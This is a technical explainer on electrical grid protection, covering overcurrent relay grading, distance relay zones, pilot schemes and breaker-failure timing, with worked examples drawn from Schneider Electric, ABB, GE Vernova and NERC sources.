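The upstream relays have to reset in time. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* explains that a relay can cancel its trip until typically 30 milliseconds before its delay ends. After that it trips even if the fault has gone. A relay also resets only once the current falls below its setting, to about 95 percent of it on modern relays. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults* therefore recommends a setting at least 5 percent above the heaviest short-term load. With a lower setting, B could keep timing on ordinary load after C had cleared the fault.

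### Grading by time, by current, or by both

The simplest relays trip after a fixed delay, however large the current. Schneider Electric gives an example with four of them in series, set to trip after 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds. The longest delay is at the source, where the most severe faults draw up to 6,000 A, compared with 1,200 A at the far end. Energy rises with the square of the current and in proportion to the delay, so the worst fault near the source releases about 75 times as much energy as the worst one at the far end.

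Grading by current avoids the delay of time grading. A fault draws less current the further it is from the source, because each stretch of line adds impedance (opposition to alternating current). An engineer can therefore set a relay to trip at once, but only for currents too large to come from a fault beyond the next relay.

This rarely works between two relays on a short cable. In another of Schneider Electric's examples, a fault at the far end of a 200-metre cable draws 8,800 A, so a relay set to that current should in theory protect the whole cable. But a fault just before the next breaker and one just after it may be only a few metres apart, and their currents differ by about 0.1 percent. The source also varies in strength. When it is weak, even a fault close to the relay draws no more than 6,800 A, so the relay would not trip for a fault anywhere on the cable.

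Grading by current works much better across a power transformer, which has a high impedance. In the same example, a fault beyond the transformer draws at most 2,200 A, while a fault on the cable feeding it draws at least 5,250 A. A relay set to 2,860 A, which is 30 percent above the lower figure to allow for errors and changes in the network, can trip without delay for a cable fault and won't trip for a fault beyond the transformer.

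Most graded circuits combine time and current, using relays that trip faster as the current rises. The most common characteristic is the standard inverse curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

t = TMS × 0.14 / (I_r^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the operating time in seconds, and I_r is the current divided by the relay's current setting. TMS is the time multiplier setting, which scales the delay in proportion. With a multiplier of 1, the relay takes 10 seconds at twice its setting, 3 seconds at ten times and 2.3 seconds at twenty times. A relay near the source can therefore have a long delay for distant faults, when it should wait, and a shorter one for heavy faults close to it.

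Other circuits use steeper curves. The "extremely inverse" curve, TMS × 80 / (I_r² − 1), is close to that of a fuse, whose melting time is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the current. It suits relays upstream of fuses, and relays on circuits where refrigerators and pumps draw a surge of current when power returns after an outage.

Many relays also have an instantaneous element, which trips without delay when the current exceeds a high threshold. It clears the heaviest faults quickly and lets the next relay upstream be faster. In one of Schneider Electric's examples, the downstream relay trips instantaneously above 500 A, so the upstream relay needs its full margin only up to 500 A rather than up to the maximum fault current of 1,100 A. Its time multiplier can then be 0.15 instead of 0.2.

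### How long the next relay has to wait

The grading margin is the time allowed between the operation of one relay and the next in line. If it is too short, both relays trip, more customers lose power than necessary, and engineers have more trouble locating the fault. Schneider Electric gives this formula for the minimum:

margin = (2E_R + E_CT) / 100 × t + t_CB + t_o + t_s

- t is the operating time of the downstream relay.
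- E_R is the relay's timing error in percent, doubled to allow for the worst case.
- E_CT is the allowance in percent for current transformer error, usually 10.
- t_CB is the time the downstream breaker takes to interrupt the current.
- t_o is the upstream relay's overshoot, the time it keeps operating after the current stops. In an old electromechanical relay, for instance, a spinning disc takes a moment to come to rest.
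- t_s is a safety margin.

The table compares Schneider Electric's example for an electromechanical relay that trips in 0.5 seconds with ABB's example for modern relays with fixed delays.

| Part of the margin | Electromechanical, inverse curve | Modern, fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Relay timing errors | 0.075 s | 0.050 s |
| Current transformer error | 0.050 s | none |
| Breaker | 0.100 s | 0.050 s |
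| Overshoot | 0.050 s | 0.030 s |
| Safety margin | 0.100 s | 0.020 s |
| Total | 0.375 s | 0.150 s |

With a fixed delay, the margin between relays needs no allowance for current transformer error, because a small error in the measured current does not change the tripping time. Relays with inverse curves do need that allowance, and ABB's margin for two modern ones is 0.36 seconds.

Many engineers use a standard figure instead of calculating each margin. This was once normally 0.5 seconds. Schneider Electric now gives 0.4 seconds as typical for electromechanical relays and 0.3 seconds for computer-based ones. *Towards Plug-and-Play Protection for Meshed Distribution Systems with DG* (2018) describes 0.3 seconds as the most frequent choice.

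The standard margin of 0.3 seconds is risky when the fault current is small and the relays are slow. The IEC standard permits a timing error of 7.5 percent, which is 0.3 seconds if the downstream relay takes 4 seconds to trip. That error equals the whole margin, so the relays could trip in the wrong order while both are within specification.

National Grid, which ran the high-voltage grid in England and Wales, used a fixed margin of 0.4 seconds where its network met those of local distribution companies. After incidents in 2003, it found that the actual margins were inconsistent and inadequate. Its policy now requires the margin to be calculated for each boundary, with a minimum of 0.4 seconds, and requires the companies to tell each other when they change a setting (National Grid, 2017).

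Lengthening the margin between two relays delays every relay further upstream. National Grid's 132 kV equipment can withstand fault current for 3 seconds. The company therefore requires backup relays at the transformers feeding that equipment to operate within 2.4 seconds, and keeps the other 0.6 seconds for two further steps in case that trip fails. With margins of 0.4 seconds, only about six relays in series fit into 2.4 seconds.

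### A worked example with three relays

Suppose relays C, B and A all use the standard inverse curve and have current settings of 200, 300 and 400 A. A fault beyond C draws 2,000 A, and the margin is 0.3 seconds. The engineer starts with the relay furthest from the source and works back, since each relay's delay depends on the one downstream of it.

For relay C, the fault current is ten times the setting, and the curve gives 2.97 seconds with a multiplier of 1. A multiplier of 0.10 reduces this to about 0.30 seconds. Relay B must therefore take 0.60 seconds. At 6.67 times its setting, the curve gives 3.62 seconds, so the relay needs a multiplier of about 0.165. Relay A must take 0.90 seconds. At five times its setting, the curve gives 4.28 seconds, so it needs a multiplier of 0.21.

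The engineer then checks the order at other currents.

| Relay | Setting | TMS | Trip at 600 A | At 1,000 A | At 2,000 A | At 4,000 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 200 A | 0.10 | 0.63 s | 0.43 s | 0.30 s | 0.23 s |
| B | 300 A | 0.165 | 1.65 s | 0.95 s | 0.60 s | 0.43 s |
| A | 400 A | 0.21 | 3.61 s | 1.59 s | 0.90 s | 0.62 s |

At lower currents the relays trip more slowly, but the gaps between their trip times are longer. At 1,000 A, B trips about 0.5 seconds after C, and A trips more than 0.6 seconds after B. At 4,000 A the gaps shrink to about 0.2 seconds, less than the margin. Mason therefore told engineers to set the delays for the largest fault current that can occur, because if the order holds at that current, it also holds at lower ones.

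The largest fault current differs for each pair of relays. A fault just beyond relay B is closer to the source than one beyond relay C, so it draws more current. If it draws 3,000 amperes, relay B trips in 0.49 seconds and relay A in 0.71, a gap of only 0.22 seconds. To widen the gap, relay A would need a multiplier of about 0.23 instead of 0.21.

Mason's rule also assumes that the relays have the same type of curve, and Schneider Electric works through a case where they do not. An extremely inverse relay is downstream of a standard inverse one, and their initial settings leave a proper margin at 15,860 A. At 8,000 A, however, the upstream relay would trip first, after 1.06 seconds, and the downstream one after 1.22. Schneider Electric fixes this by raising the upstream multiplier from 0.15 to 0.275, which makes that relay slower at every current.

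### Parallel lines and rings

Delays alone are not enough when fault current can reach a relay from either side. Suppose the parallel lines in the seven-breaker network had only overcurrent relays. When a fault occurs on the north line, some of the current arrives through breaker 2. The rest flows along the south line, through breaker 5, across the east busbar and back through breaker 3. Breakers 3 and 5 carry the same current, so if their relays have the same settings, both trip and the town loses power. A longer delay on breaker 5 would keep the south line in service. But if the fault were on the south line, breaker 3 would then open first and disconnect the healthy north line.

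A directional relay solves this problem. It compares the timing of the current with that of the voltage to tell which way the fault current is flowing, and trips only if it flows from the busbar into the line. For the fault on the north line, the relay at breaker 3 trips, but the one at breaker 5 does not, because the current is flowing out of its line. Both relays can be fast and sensitive because load never flows in their tripping direction. Schneider Electric gives the usual settings as half the normal full load and a multiplier of 0.1. Breaker 3 opens before the relay at breaker 4 finishes timing, so that relay resets. The relay at breaker 2 still carries fault current and trips to complete the isolation.

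The relay needs a voltage to compare with, but a short circuit very close to it can reduce the voltage almost to zero. ABB describes relays that store the voltage from just before the fault and use that instead.

Distribution companies often connect substations in a ring, so that each can receive power from either side. To grade a ring with one source, engineers imagine it open at the source, grade the relays that trip for clockwise current, and then do the same for anticlockwise current. Schneider Electric gives these delays for a ring of six lines, numbered clockwise from the source:

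| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 | Line 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay tripping for clockwise current | 2.1 s | 1.7 s | 1.3 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Relay tripping for anticlockwise current | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | 2.1 s |

If a fault occurs on line 3, current reaches it from both sides. Clockwise current passes through relays set to 2.1, 1.7 and 1.3 seconds, and the first of these to trip is the 1.3-second relay on line 3. Anticlockwise current passes through relays set to 2.1, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 seconds, and the first of these to trip is the 0.9-second relay, also on line 3. The 0.1-second relay on line 1 carries fault current too, but in the wrong direction, so it does not trip. Only line 3 goes out of service, and every substation keeps its supply.

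Full selectivity may be impossible when the ring has a second source. Schneider Electric suggests opening the ring at one of the sources as soon as a fault occurs, or putting unit protection on the section between the sources. Mason considered networks of interlocking loops the hardest to coordinate, because the engineer can proceed only by trial and error. Some could be selective only if the utility normally left certain breakers open, closing them in emergencies. Because of this difficulty, engineers often chose distance relays instead, which also use delays for faults beyond their own line.

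### Interlocking signals

Time grading is particularly slow for a fault on a busbar. Suppose the west busbar in the seven-breaker network had no differential relay and depended on an overcurrent relay at breaker 1. That relay would have to wait for the line relays at breakers 2 and 4 even if the fault was on the busbar. Zone-selective interlocking removes most of this wait by having the downstream relays signal when the fault is beyond them.

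- If the fault is on a line, the relays at breaker 1 and on that line both detect the current. The line relay sends a signal that blocks the fast element of the relay at breaker 1, and then trips its own breaker.
- If the fault is on the busbar, no fault current flows out through breakers 2 and 4, so their relays send no signal. The relay at breaker 1 trips after a short pause.

ABB puts the pause at about 100 milliseconds. The downstream relay needs up to 40 milliseconds to detect the fault and send its signal, and the upstream relay needs up to 30 to receive the signal and cancel its trip. The rest is a safety margin for current transformer saturation.

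If the upstream relay detects a fault but receives no blocking signal, it trips as though the fault were on the busbar. If a broken wire stops the signal during a line fault, the relay at breaker 1 may therefore trip and disconnect both lines. Generators or motors on an outgoing circuit can also cause a false blocking signal by feeding current back into a busbar fault. If that circuit's relay responds to this current, it blocks the trip that should clear the fault. ABB's remedy is to use a directional relay or to set the relay above the largest current that can flow back.

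ABB also says that engineers must always keep time grading in parallel, because the interlocked zones do not extend into one another and provide no backup. Interlocking therefore speeds up tripping in the normal case, and the slower time-graded delays still apply if a breaker fails to open.

American factories and large buildings use interlocking mainly to protect electricians from long-lasting arcs, which can burn them severely. EC&M's *Arc (Incident) Energy Reduction* notes that coordination without interlocking may make a fault last longer. The 2014 US National Electrical Code, as reproduced by IEEE (2018), requires a way to clear faults faster on breakers whose trip setting can be 1,200 A or higher. The accepted methods include interlocking, differential relays and a switch that makes the breaker trip faster during maintenance.

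### What a coordination study needs, and what makes it invalid

Before choosing settings, engineers calculate the currents that faults would produce, since they can rarely test a network with real short circuits. Schneider Electric lists the data they need:

- a diagram of the network showing every protective device and current transformer, with its rating
- the impedance of each line, transformer and rotating machine
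- the largest and smallest fault current through each device
- the heaviest load, including the surges when motors start and transformers are energised
- how quickly the fault current from generators decays, how much heat the transformers can withstand, and how accurately the current transformers perform

Engineers use the largest fault current to set the delays, as in the worked example, and the smallest to check that a relay will operate at all. Mason advised setting the current at which a relay operates low enough that the weakest fault it must detect produces at least 1.5 times that current.

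Finding the extremes takes some work because they depend on which generators and lines are in service. *Efficient Extreme Operating Condition Search for Online Relay Setting Calculation* (2025) uses a neural network to search for the operating condition that produces the largest current at the end of a line.

Even with good data, engineers often cannot satisfy every requirement. Schneider Electric says that grading is rarely satisfactory for all faults except in very simple networks. One common obstacle is a relay owned by another company, which may refuse to change the settings. Engineers then have to accept that the relays will not coordinate over part of the range of fault currents.

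A coordination study becomes invalid when fault currents change, and Mason considered overcurrent relays the first to need readjustment as a network changes. In the worked example, a 15 percent rise in fault current, from 2,000 to 2,300 A, reduces the margins from 0.30 seconds to about 0.28 and 0.27 seconds. New generation can cause such a rise, and *Mitigating the Impact of Distributed Generations on Relay Coordination* (2021) warns that the upstream relay may then trip first.

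NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North America's main grid, gives owners two options in its standard *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*. They can repeat their coordination studies at least every six years, or compare fault currents at least that often and repeat a study if the current at a busbar has changed by 15 percent or more from its baseline. If the baseline is 10,000 A, a rise to 11,500 A requires a new study, but a rise to 11,250 A does not. The baseline stays the same until the owner does a new study, so several small increases count together toward the 15 percent. Differential relays are exempt because their settings do not depend on the fault current. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in *Order No. 847* (2018).

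Switching can invalidate relay settings much faster than gradual growth does. *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) simulates a small network in which three relays must trip to isolate a fault at one busbar. Opening two switches makes the network radial. One relay must then clear the same fault, with two others behind it as backup, so the relays need different settings.

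For networks that change this often, *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) describes research on relays that adjust their time multipliers to operating conditions in real time. Such relays would avoid outdated settings, but the order in which they trip would depend on working measurements and communication links. With fixed settings, the engineer can check that order in advance.

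## Distance relays, which estimate from one end how far away a fault is

The reach of an overcurrent relay changes with the strength of the source. A distance relay largely avoids this problem by measuring voltage as well as current. It uses the ratio of the two to estimate how far away the fault is, and needs no measurement from the other end of the line.

### Voltage divided by current

A line's impedance grows with its length. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays*, another chapter by Mason, gives a rough figure of 0.8 Ω per mile for overhead lines, so a 50-mile line has about 40 Ω. A solid short circuit reduces the voltage at the fault almost to zero. The voltage that remains at the relay drives the fault current through the stretch of line in between, so dividing it by the current gives the impedance of that stretch. Engineers call the result the apparent impedance:

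apparent impedance = voltage at the relay ÷ current at the relay

If a 345 kV line with an impedance of 40 Ω has a three-phase short circuit at its midpoint, the relay might measure 133 kV and 6,640 A with a strong source, or 66 kV and 3,320 A with a weak one. Dividing voltage by current gives about 20 Ω in both cases, which is half the line's impedance. In normal operation, with 199 kV from each phase to ground and a load of 1,000 A, the apparent impedance is 199 Ω, far more than that of the whole line.

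Many relays reach the same decision without dividing. *Settings Considerations for Distance Elements in Line Protection Applications* (Kasztenny, 2021) describes the basic comparison. The relay multiplies the measured current by the impedance at the limit of its zone to get the voltage it would measure for a fault at that limit. If the actual voltage is lower, the fault is nearer than the limit.

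Distance relays are still less accurate when the source is very weak. A relay that measures 20 V and 10 A from its transformers calculates the same impedance as one that measures 1 V and 0.5 A, but half a volt of interference changes the first result by 2.5 percent and the second by 50 percent.

### Three zones, each with a longer delay

A distance relay usually has three zones, which all start at the relay and each reach further than the last. In the network below, the relay at breaker A responds to faults to its right.

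```
source ──[A]──── 40 Ω line ────[B]── middle busbar ──[C]──── 32 Ω line ────[D]── far busbar
```

The reaches in the table follow the setting rules in Aristidou's lecture. The times, which include the time the breaker takes to open, come from *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection* (McDermott, Doty and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy.

| Zone | Rule | Reach | Typical clearing time at 60 Hz |
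|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the first line | 32 Ω | 5 cycles (0.08 s) |
| 2 | 120% of the first line | 48 Ω | 25 cycles (0.4 s) |
| 3 | The first line plus 120% of the second | 78.4 Ω | 60 to 90 cycles (1 to 1.5 s) |

Zone 1 has no deliberate delay. Zone 2 has to extend past the middle busbar to reliably cover the last fifth of the line, so it also covers the first 8 Ω of the next line, where the relay at C should act first. Zone 2's delay gives C time to clear a fault there. Zone 3 backs up the whole next line, so it has to wait longer than C's own zone 2.

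These delays work only if A's zone 2 ends before C's zone 1 does. In the example, C's zone 1 covers 25.6 Ω of the second line and ends 65.6 Ω from A, well beyond the end of A's zone 2 at 48 Ω. If the second line were only 8 Ω long, C's zone 1 would end 46.4 Ω from A. A fault at 47 Ω would then be in zone 2 of both relays, and both might trip. GE Vernova's remedy is to lengthen A's zone 2 delay.

The relay at B has the same zones facing A. Each zone 1 covers 80 percent of the line, so both breakers open without delay only for faults in the middle 60 percent, where the two zones overlap. For a fault close to B, breaker B opens in 5 cycles but breaker A takes 25.

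The extra 20 cycles can bring a grid close to instability. When McDermott and colleagues simulated a fault on a 2,000-busbar model of the Texas grid, a generator's rotor swung by about 12 degrees with zone 1 clearing and 27 degrees with zone 2 clearing, which left the system barely stable. Up to 90 percent of faults are temporary and disappear once the line is dead, but a longer arc is more likely to do permanent damage. Reclosing also takes longer, because breaker B, which could otherwise reclose after as little as 12 cycles, has to allow time for A to open or it will close onto the fault.

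### Why zone 1 must stop short of the far end

A relay overreaches if it responds to faults beyond its intended limit, and underreaches if it misses faults within that limit. Zone 1 must not reach past the end of the line, because it trips without delay and leaves no time for another relay to act first. If engineers set it to the line's full 40 Ω and it overreached by 5 percent, it would trip for faults up to 2 Ω into the next line, at the same time as C.

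Kasztenny adds up the typical errors for a fault between phases:

| Source of error | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Voltage transformers | 5% |
| Current transformers | 10% |
| Line impedance data | 5% |
| Relay, steady measurement | 1% |
| Relay, distorted waveform at the start of a fault | 5% |
| Total if all act in the same direction | 26% |

In that worst case, a fault at the middle busbar, 40 Ω away, would appear to be only 29.6 Ω away and fall inside zone 1. The strictly safe setting is therefore 74 percent of the line. Engineers commonly use 80 percent because the errors partly cancel. Current transformers, for instance, tend to read low during faults, which makes the fault look further away.

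Faults to ground need a larger margin, and a reach of 75 percent is common. Part of the fault current returns through the earth, whose impedance varies with the soil and between wet and dry seasons. Nearby lines can also induce a voltage that shifts the distance estimate in either direction. If good records from earlier faults let engineers calculate a line's impedance more accurately, Kasztenny would consider a reach of 85 or 90 percent.

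A brief delay can remove the error from a distorted waveform, but the other errors last as long as the fault. Older electromechanical relays had some accidental protection against both kinds. They operated more slowly for faults near the limit of their zone, especially with a weak source, so the next relay had often cleared a fault beyond it before they finished operating. Microprocessor relays don't slow down this way unless their designers program them to. Kasztenny therefore warns against copying settings from an old relay to a new one, even settings that have worked for years.

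Underreach is the more serious error for zone 2, because A would then give no prompt protection against some faults near the end of the line. Engineers set zone 1 for security and zone 2 for dependability.

### When other sources make a fault look further away

The calculation so far assumes that the same current flows all the way from the relay to the fault. Suppose a fault occurs on the second line, 5 Ω past the middle busbar. It is 45 Ω from A, inside zone 2. But other lines and generators also feed current into that busbar, so the current in the second line is three times the current at A. For every ampere at A, the voltage there is:

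(1 × 40) + (3 × 5) = 55 volts

The apparent impedance is therefore 55 Ω, so the fault appears to be outside A's zone 2. Engineers call the additional current "infeed". The infeed makes no difference if C trips as intended, but if C fails, A responds only in zone 3, after a second or more instead of 0.4 seconds.

Infeed shortens zone 3 much more. Without infeed, the zone extends past the end of the second line, but when infeed triples the current in that line, the 38.4 Ω of reach beyond the busbar covers only 12.8 Ω, or 40 percent of the line. A would not respond to a fault beyond that point. Zone 3 would need a reach of 136 Ω to cover the whole line under these conditions.

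Engineers could lengthen the reach to allow for the infeed, but the relay would then reach too far whenever the other sources were out of service. According to GE Vernova, engineers usually set the relay as if there were no infeed and accept some underreach, which the company considers preferable to overreach. In the same chapter, the company recommends that zone 3 reach past the longest adjoining line "so far as possible", even with infeed. Avoiding overreach can conflict with this recommendation in a strongly connected grid.

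Fault resistance is another source of error. In *Geometry of Distance Protection*, Taylor and Domínguez-García (2025) point out that the relay can measure neither this resistance nor the current arriving from the other end of the line. A 2 Ω arc adds 2 Ω to the measurement if all the current comes from the relay's end. If the far end supplies three times as much current as the relay's end, the arc adds 8 Ω. The magnification disappears once the far breaker opens.

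Before that, the effect on the distance estimate depends on the relative timing of the two currents. If they are out of step, the fault can look nearer or further away than it is. These errors are one reason relays trip for a whole region of impedances. The standard adjustments for remote current assume conventional generators, so relays can misoperate where inverters supply much of that current.

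### When load looks like a fault

Load can also enter a long zone 3. An impedance has an angle as well as a size, and the angle shows how far the current lags behind the voltage. On the example line, fault current lags by about 80 degrees, while load current lags much less. Many distance relays have a mho characteristic, a circular trip region that reaches furthest at or near the line's own angle. At any other angle, the reach is shorter:

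reach at a given angle = setting × cos(80° − angle)

With the 78.4 Ω setting of zone 3 and a load angle of 30 degrees:

78.4 × cos 50° ≈ 50.4 Ω

Suppose the line operates at 345 kV and its voltage has fallen to 85 percent. The current that produces an apparent impedance of 50.4 Ω is:

0.85 × 345,000 ÷ (√3 × 50.4) ≈ 3,360 A

Any larger load at that voltage and angle looks like a fault in zone 3, a problem engineers call load encroachment. If the load lasts longer than the delay, the relay disconnects a healthy line, as happened to the Sammis-Star line in Ohio during the 2003 blackout. The 85 percent and 30 degrees are test conditions in the American rules that FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved after that blackout.

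Falling voltage brings a load closer to the trip region, both because the voltage itself is lower and because customers' equipment may draw more current to maintain the same power. If the power stays constant, the apparent impedance falls with the square of the voltage. A load of 69 Ω at normal voltage would be about 50 Ω at 85 percent of that voltage, just inside zone 3.

Extending zone 3 to 136 Ω to allow for infeed lowers the limit from 3,360 A to about 1,940 A. Zone 2, at 48 Ω, would not trip below about 5,490 A. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2024) says that mho relays set to 125 percent of the line's length caused none of the documented cascading outages under steady conditions. The concern after the 2003 blackout was mainly about zone 3.

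NERC (2005) lists several ways to keep load out of the trip region. Engineers can tilt the circle so it reaches furthest at a steeper angle, narrow it to a lens shape, or add straight boundaries, called blinders, that cut off the side where load appears. Some relays also have a load-encroachment function. In the example, tilting the circle from 80 to 90 degrees without changing its reach along the line raises the limit from 3,360 A to about 4,250 A. But a narrower region can exclude faults with high arc resistance, which lie on the same side as load.

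Generators swinging against one another after a disturbance can move the apparent impedance into the trip region too. Many relays guard against this with a larger circle around the trip region. During a fault, the impedance crosses the gap between the circles almost instantly, while a swing takes longer, so the relay blocks the trip if the impedance stays in the gap for a set time. But heavy load can also keep the impedance there, and if the block can't reset, the relay will then miss a real fault.

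### Permission and blocking signals

Two distance relays can quickly clear faults along the whole line if each signals the fault's direction to the other. Engineers call this a pilot scheme, after the "pilot wires" that once carried the signals. Kasztenny, Mynam and colleagues (2020), in *Permissive or Blocking Pilot Protection Schemes?*, explain that each relay needs to send only a single bit.

In a permissive scheme, both relays have a fast element that reaches past the far end of the line, typically to about 120 percent of the line's length. A relay that detects a fault in the direction of the line sends the other a permission signal. Each relay trips only if it has detected such a fault and received the other's signal.

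- If the fault is 36 Ω from A, it is on the line. The relays at A and B both detect it ahead of them, exchange permission and trip. Clearing takes about 4 cycles by McDermott and colleagues' figures, compared with 25 for A's zone 2.
- If the fault is 45 Ω from A, it is on the next line. The relay at A detects it, but for the relay at B it is in the opposite direction, so B sends no permission and A does not trip quickly. A's zone 2 can still act later as backup.

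A blocking scheme, which dates from the 1930s, uses the opposite signal. A relay that detects a fault behind it, outside the line, sends a block to the relay at the other end. That relay trips if it detects a fault ahead and no block arrives during a short wait. The wait makes the scheme slightly slower, at about 5 cycles in total.

If the signal is lost, the two schemes fail in opposite ways.

| | Permissive scheme | Blocking scheme |
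|---|---|---|
| Signal lost, fault on the line | No fast trip through the scheme; the ordinary zones still work | Trips correctly |
| Signal lost, fault just beyond the line | Does not trip quickly | Trips wrongly |
| False signal, fault on the line | Trips correctly | No fast trip through the scheme |
| False signal, fault just beyond the line | Can trip wrongly | Does not trip quickly |

Losing the signal therefore makes a permissive scheme less dependable and a blocking scheme less secure. In a permissive scheme, a false signal cannot trip the line by itself, because the relay must also detect a fault.

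If the signal fails in a permissive scheme, the ordinary zones still provide protection. But some utilities send the signal along the protected line itself, where a fault may interrupt it just when a permissive scheme needs it. This matters less for a blocking scheme, which needs the signal only when the fault is elsewhere and the line is intact. Kasztenny and colleagues give this as a traditional reason for choosing blocking schemes, and note that a lasting loss of signal is less of a concern with modern channels, which monitor themselves.

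A permissive scheme may not trip quickly when one end of the line has only a weak source. Too little current may flow there for the relay to detect a fault, so it sends no permission to the relay at the strong end. Engineers can add logic at the weak end that returns the strong end's signal as permission if the weak-end relay has not detected a fault behind it. Fast tripping then depends partly on a relay not detecting a fault, as in a blocking scheme.

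This extra logic also removes an advantage that permissive schemes have under heavy load. Load enters a line at one end and leaves at the other, so it does not normally register as a fault on the line at both relays. NERC therefore accepts that a line protected by a permissive scheme without the extra logic can carry more load than the reach of its relays would suggest. The allowance does not apply if the same relay elements can also trip alone after a zone 2 delay, and blocking schemes generally do not qualify.

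### An estimated boundary and a measured one

Infeed and fault resistance shift the far limit of a distance relay's zone, but not the boundary of a differential relay's zone. Distance relays also depend on a voltage measurement. If a fuse blows in the voltage transformer's circuit, the measured voltage may fall to zero while load current continues. The apparent impedance is then zero, as it would be for a fault right beside the relay, so the relay needs separate logic to block the trip.

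In return, a distance relay can protect most of a line at full speed without communication and can back up the next line, whereas a line differential relay needs communication and protects only its own line.

A pilot scheme sets a firmer boundary than a distance relay alone and needs much less data than a line differential scheme. Each relay's reach is still an estimate, but it only has to extend safely past the far end of the line. The relay at that end then uses the direction of the current to determine whether the fault is on the line. Kasztenny and colleagues classify pilot schemes as unit protection, and report that utilities often install a pilot scheme and a differential scheme on the same line as independent systems.

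## Backup and breaker-failure protection, which act when the first trip fails

A utility that installs two independent relay systems on a line can lose either one and still clear a fault. But both systems normally trip the same breaker, so the fault continues if that breaker fails to open. Utilities therefore add backup protection, which acts if the fault is still there after the primary protection has had time to clear it. Local backup is in the same substation as the primary protection, and remote backup is in neighbouring substations.

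Altuve, Thompson and Mooney (2006), in *Advances in Breaker-Failure Protection*, compare the two on a network like this one:

```
B ──[1]────────[2]── upper busbar ──[5]──── fault ────[6]── D
                          │
                         [T]
                          │
A ──[3]────────[4]── lower busbar ──[7]───────────────[8]── E
```

Both busbars are in substation C, and breaker T joins them. Current can reach the fault from all four other substations. Breaker 6 opens correctly at D, so the table covers only the other breakers.

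| Protection | Trigger | Fault cleared after | Breakers that open | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two primary relays, either of which can trip | The fault | About 50 ms | 5 | Faulted line |
| Breaker-failure protection | Trip signal to breaker 5, and current still flowing when a timer ends | About 150 ms | 2, T | Faulted line, upper busbar, line to B at C's end |
| Remote backup | The fault, if it outlasts a longer delay | 300 ms to 1 s or more | 1, 3, 8 | All four lines and both busbars |

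If one primary relay fails, the other trips breaker 5 just as quickly, without taking healthy equipment out of service. Electrical Engineering Portal's *The art of fault clearance in transmission systems* gives the usual operating time of such relays as under two cycles. Each relay can have its own trip coil on the breaker, so a broken wire to one coil does not stop the other from working. Altuve and colleagues note that utilities tend to duplicate everything on transmission lines except the breaker, which is the most expensive part. Breaker-failure protection uses the surrounding breakers in place of a duplicate.

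Breaker-failure protection can act only if a relay has sent a trip signal. If neither primary relay sends one, the breaker-failure timer never starts, and slower backup relays have to clear the fault even though breaker 5 works. NERC (2017) distinguishes between a failed breaker and a failed relay component with no duplicate, because the events that lead to delayed clearing can be quite different.

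### How breaker-failure logic works

Suppose breaker 5 sticks during the fault in the diagram.

1. A line relay at C signals breaker 5 to open. The same signal starts a timer in the breaker-failure logic.
2. In many schemes, the logic also sends breaker 5 a second trip signal, called a retrip, usually without delay. If the only problem was a loose wire or a dead trip coil, the breaker may open now.
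3. A detector measures the current through breaker 5. If the breaker has interrupted the current, the detector resets before the timer ends, and the surrounding breakers stay closed.
4. If current is still flowing when the timer ends, the logic trips breakers 2 and T and blocks them from closing again.
5. If the utility has a communication channel to D, the logic can also send an intertrip to breaker 6.

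The intertrip matters most when the fault is on the upper busbar. For a fault on the line, the relays at D trip breaker 6 without a signal from C. But a busbar fault is beyond the line from D, so if breaker 5 fails to open, D keeps feeding the fault until its zone 2 delay ends. Breaker 6 may then reclose onto the fault. An intertrip avoids the delay and can block the reclosing.

The logic relies mainly on current because a failed breaker's position contacts can indicate that it is open while its main contacts are still closed. However, some faults inside transformers and many abnormal conditions in generators draw too little current for the detector, so engineers have to use the position contacts as well in those cases.

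In the simplest logic, the timer runs only while the detector measures enough current. This can delay the timer where two breakers connect a line to its substation, because one may carry most of the fault current until it opens, and only then does the other carry enough to start its timer. A saturated current transformer can also make the detector drop out and reset the timer. Altuve and colleagues' solution is to start the timer on the trip signal alone and check the current when the timer expires.

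A false operation is serious because it disconnects all the zones next to the breaker. It often begins when someone tests a relay whose trip signal still reaches the breaker-failure timer. The current detector should prevent a trip, but on some lines the weakest fault draws less current than the heaviest load, so engineers have to set the detector low enough that load alone can activate it. The retrip then limits the damage by opening one healthy breaker, which stops the current so that the surrounding breakers stay closed.

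### A budget of 150 milliseconds

The delay has to be long enough for a healthy breaker to finish opening. A fast scheme on a 60 Hz grid might allow these times:

| Step | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Primary relay detects the fault and sends the trip signal | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Breaker 5 should interrupt the current | 33 ms | 50 ms |
| Current detector resets | 17 ms | 67 ms |
| Safety margin | 50 ms | 117 ms |
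| Breakers 2 and T interrupt the current | 33 ms | 150 ms |

The timer covers the three middle steps, so engineers would set it to 100 milliseconds, or six cycles. *Summary of Revision, IEEE C37.119-2016, Guide for Breaker Failure Protection* (Whittaker, Mulawarman and colleagues) gives 6 to 12 cycles as typical, so this example is at the fast end. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009) has an example with an eight-cycle timer, in which the fault clears after 12 cycles, or 200 milliseconds. Many utilities also put a lockout relay between the logic and the surrounding breakers. It adds about another cycle and prevents the breakers from reclosing until someone resets it. If the far end needs an intertrip, the breaker there may open later than the local ones because the signal takes time to arrive.

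The detector needs time to reset because a current transformer can keep sending current to it after the breaker has opened. Energy trapped in the transformer's core produces a current that decays gradually, which a simple detector can register as fault current. Unlike alternating current, the decaying current does not cross zero, and some newer relays use this difference to detect an open breaker in less than one cycle.

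A 50-millisecond margin is tight. Altuve and colleagues say the margin should cover a breaker that is at least one cycle slower than its rating, a variation of 2 to 50 milliseconds in when the timer starts, at least a millisecond of timer error, and another two or three cycles for safety. Even with the minimum value for each, these allowances add up to about 53 milliseconds.

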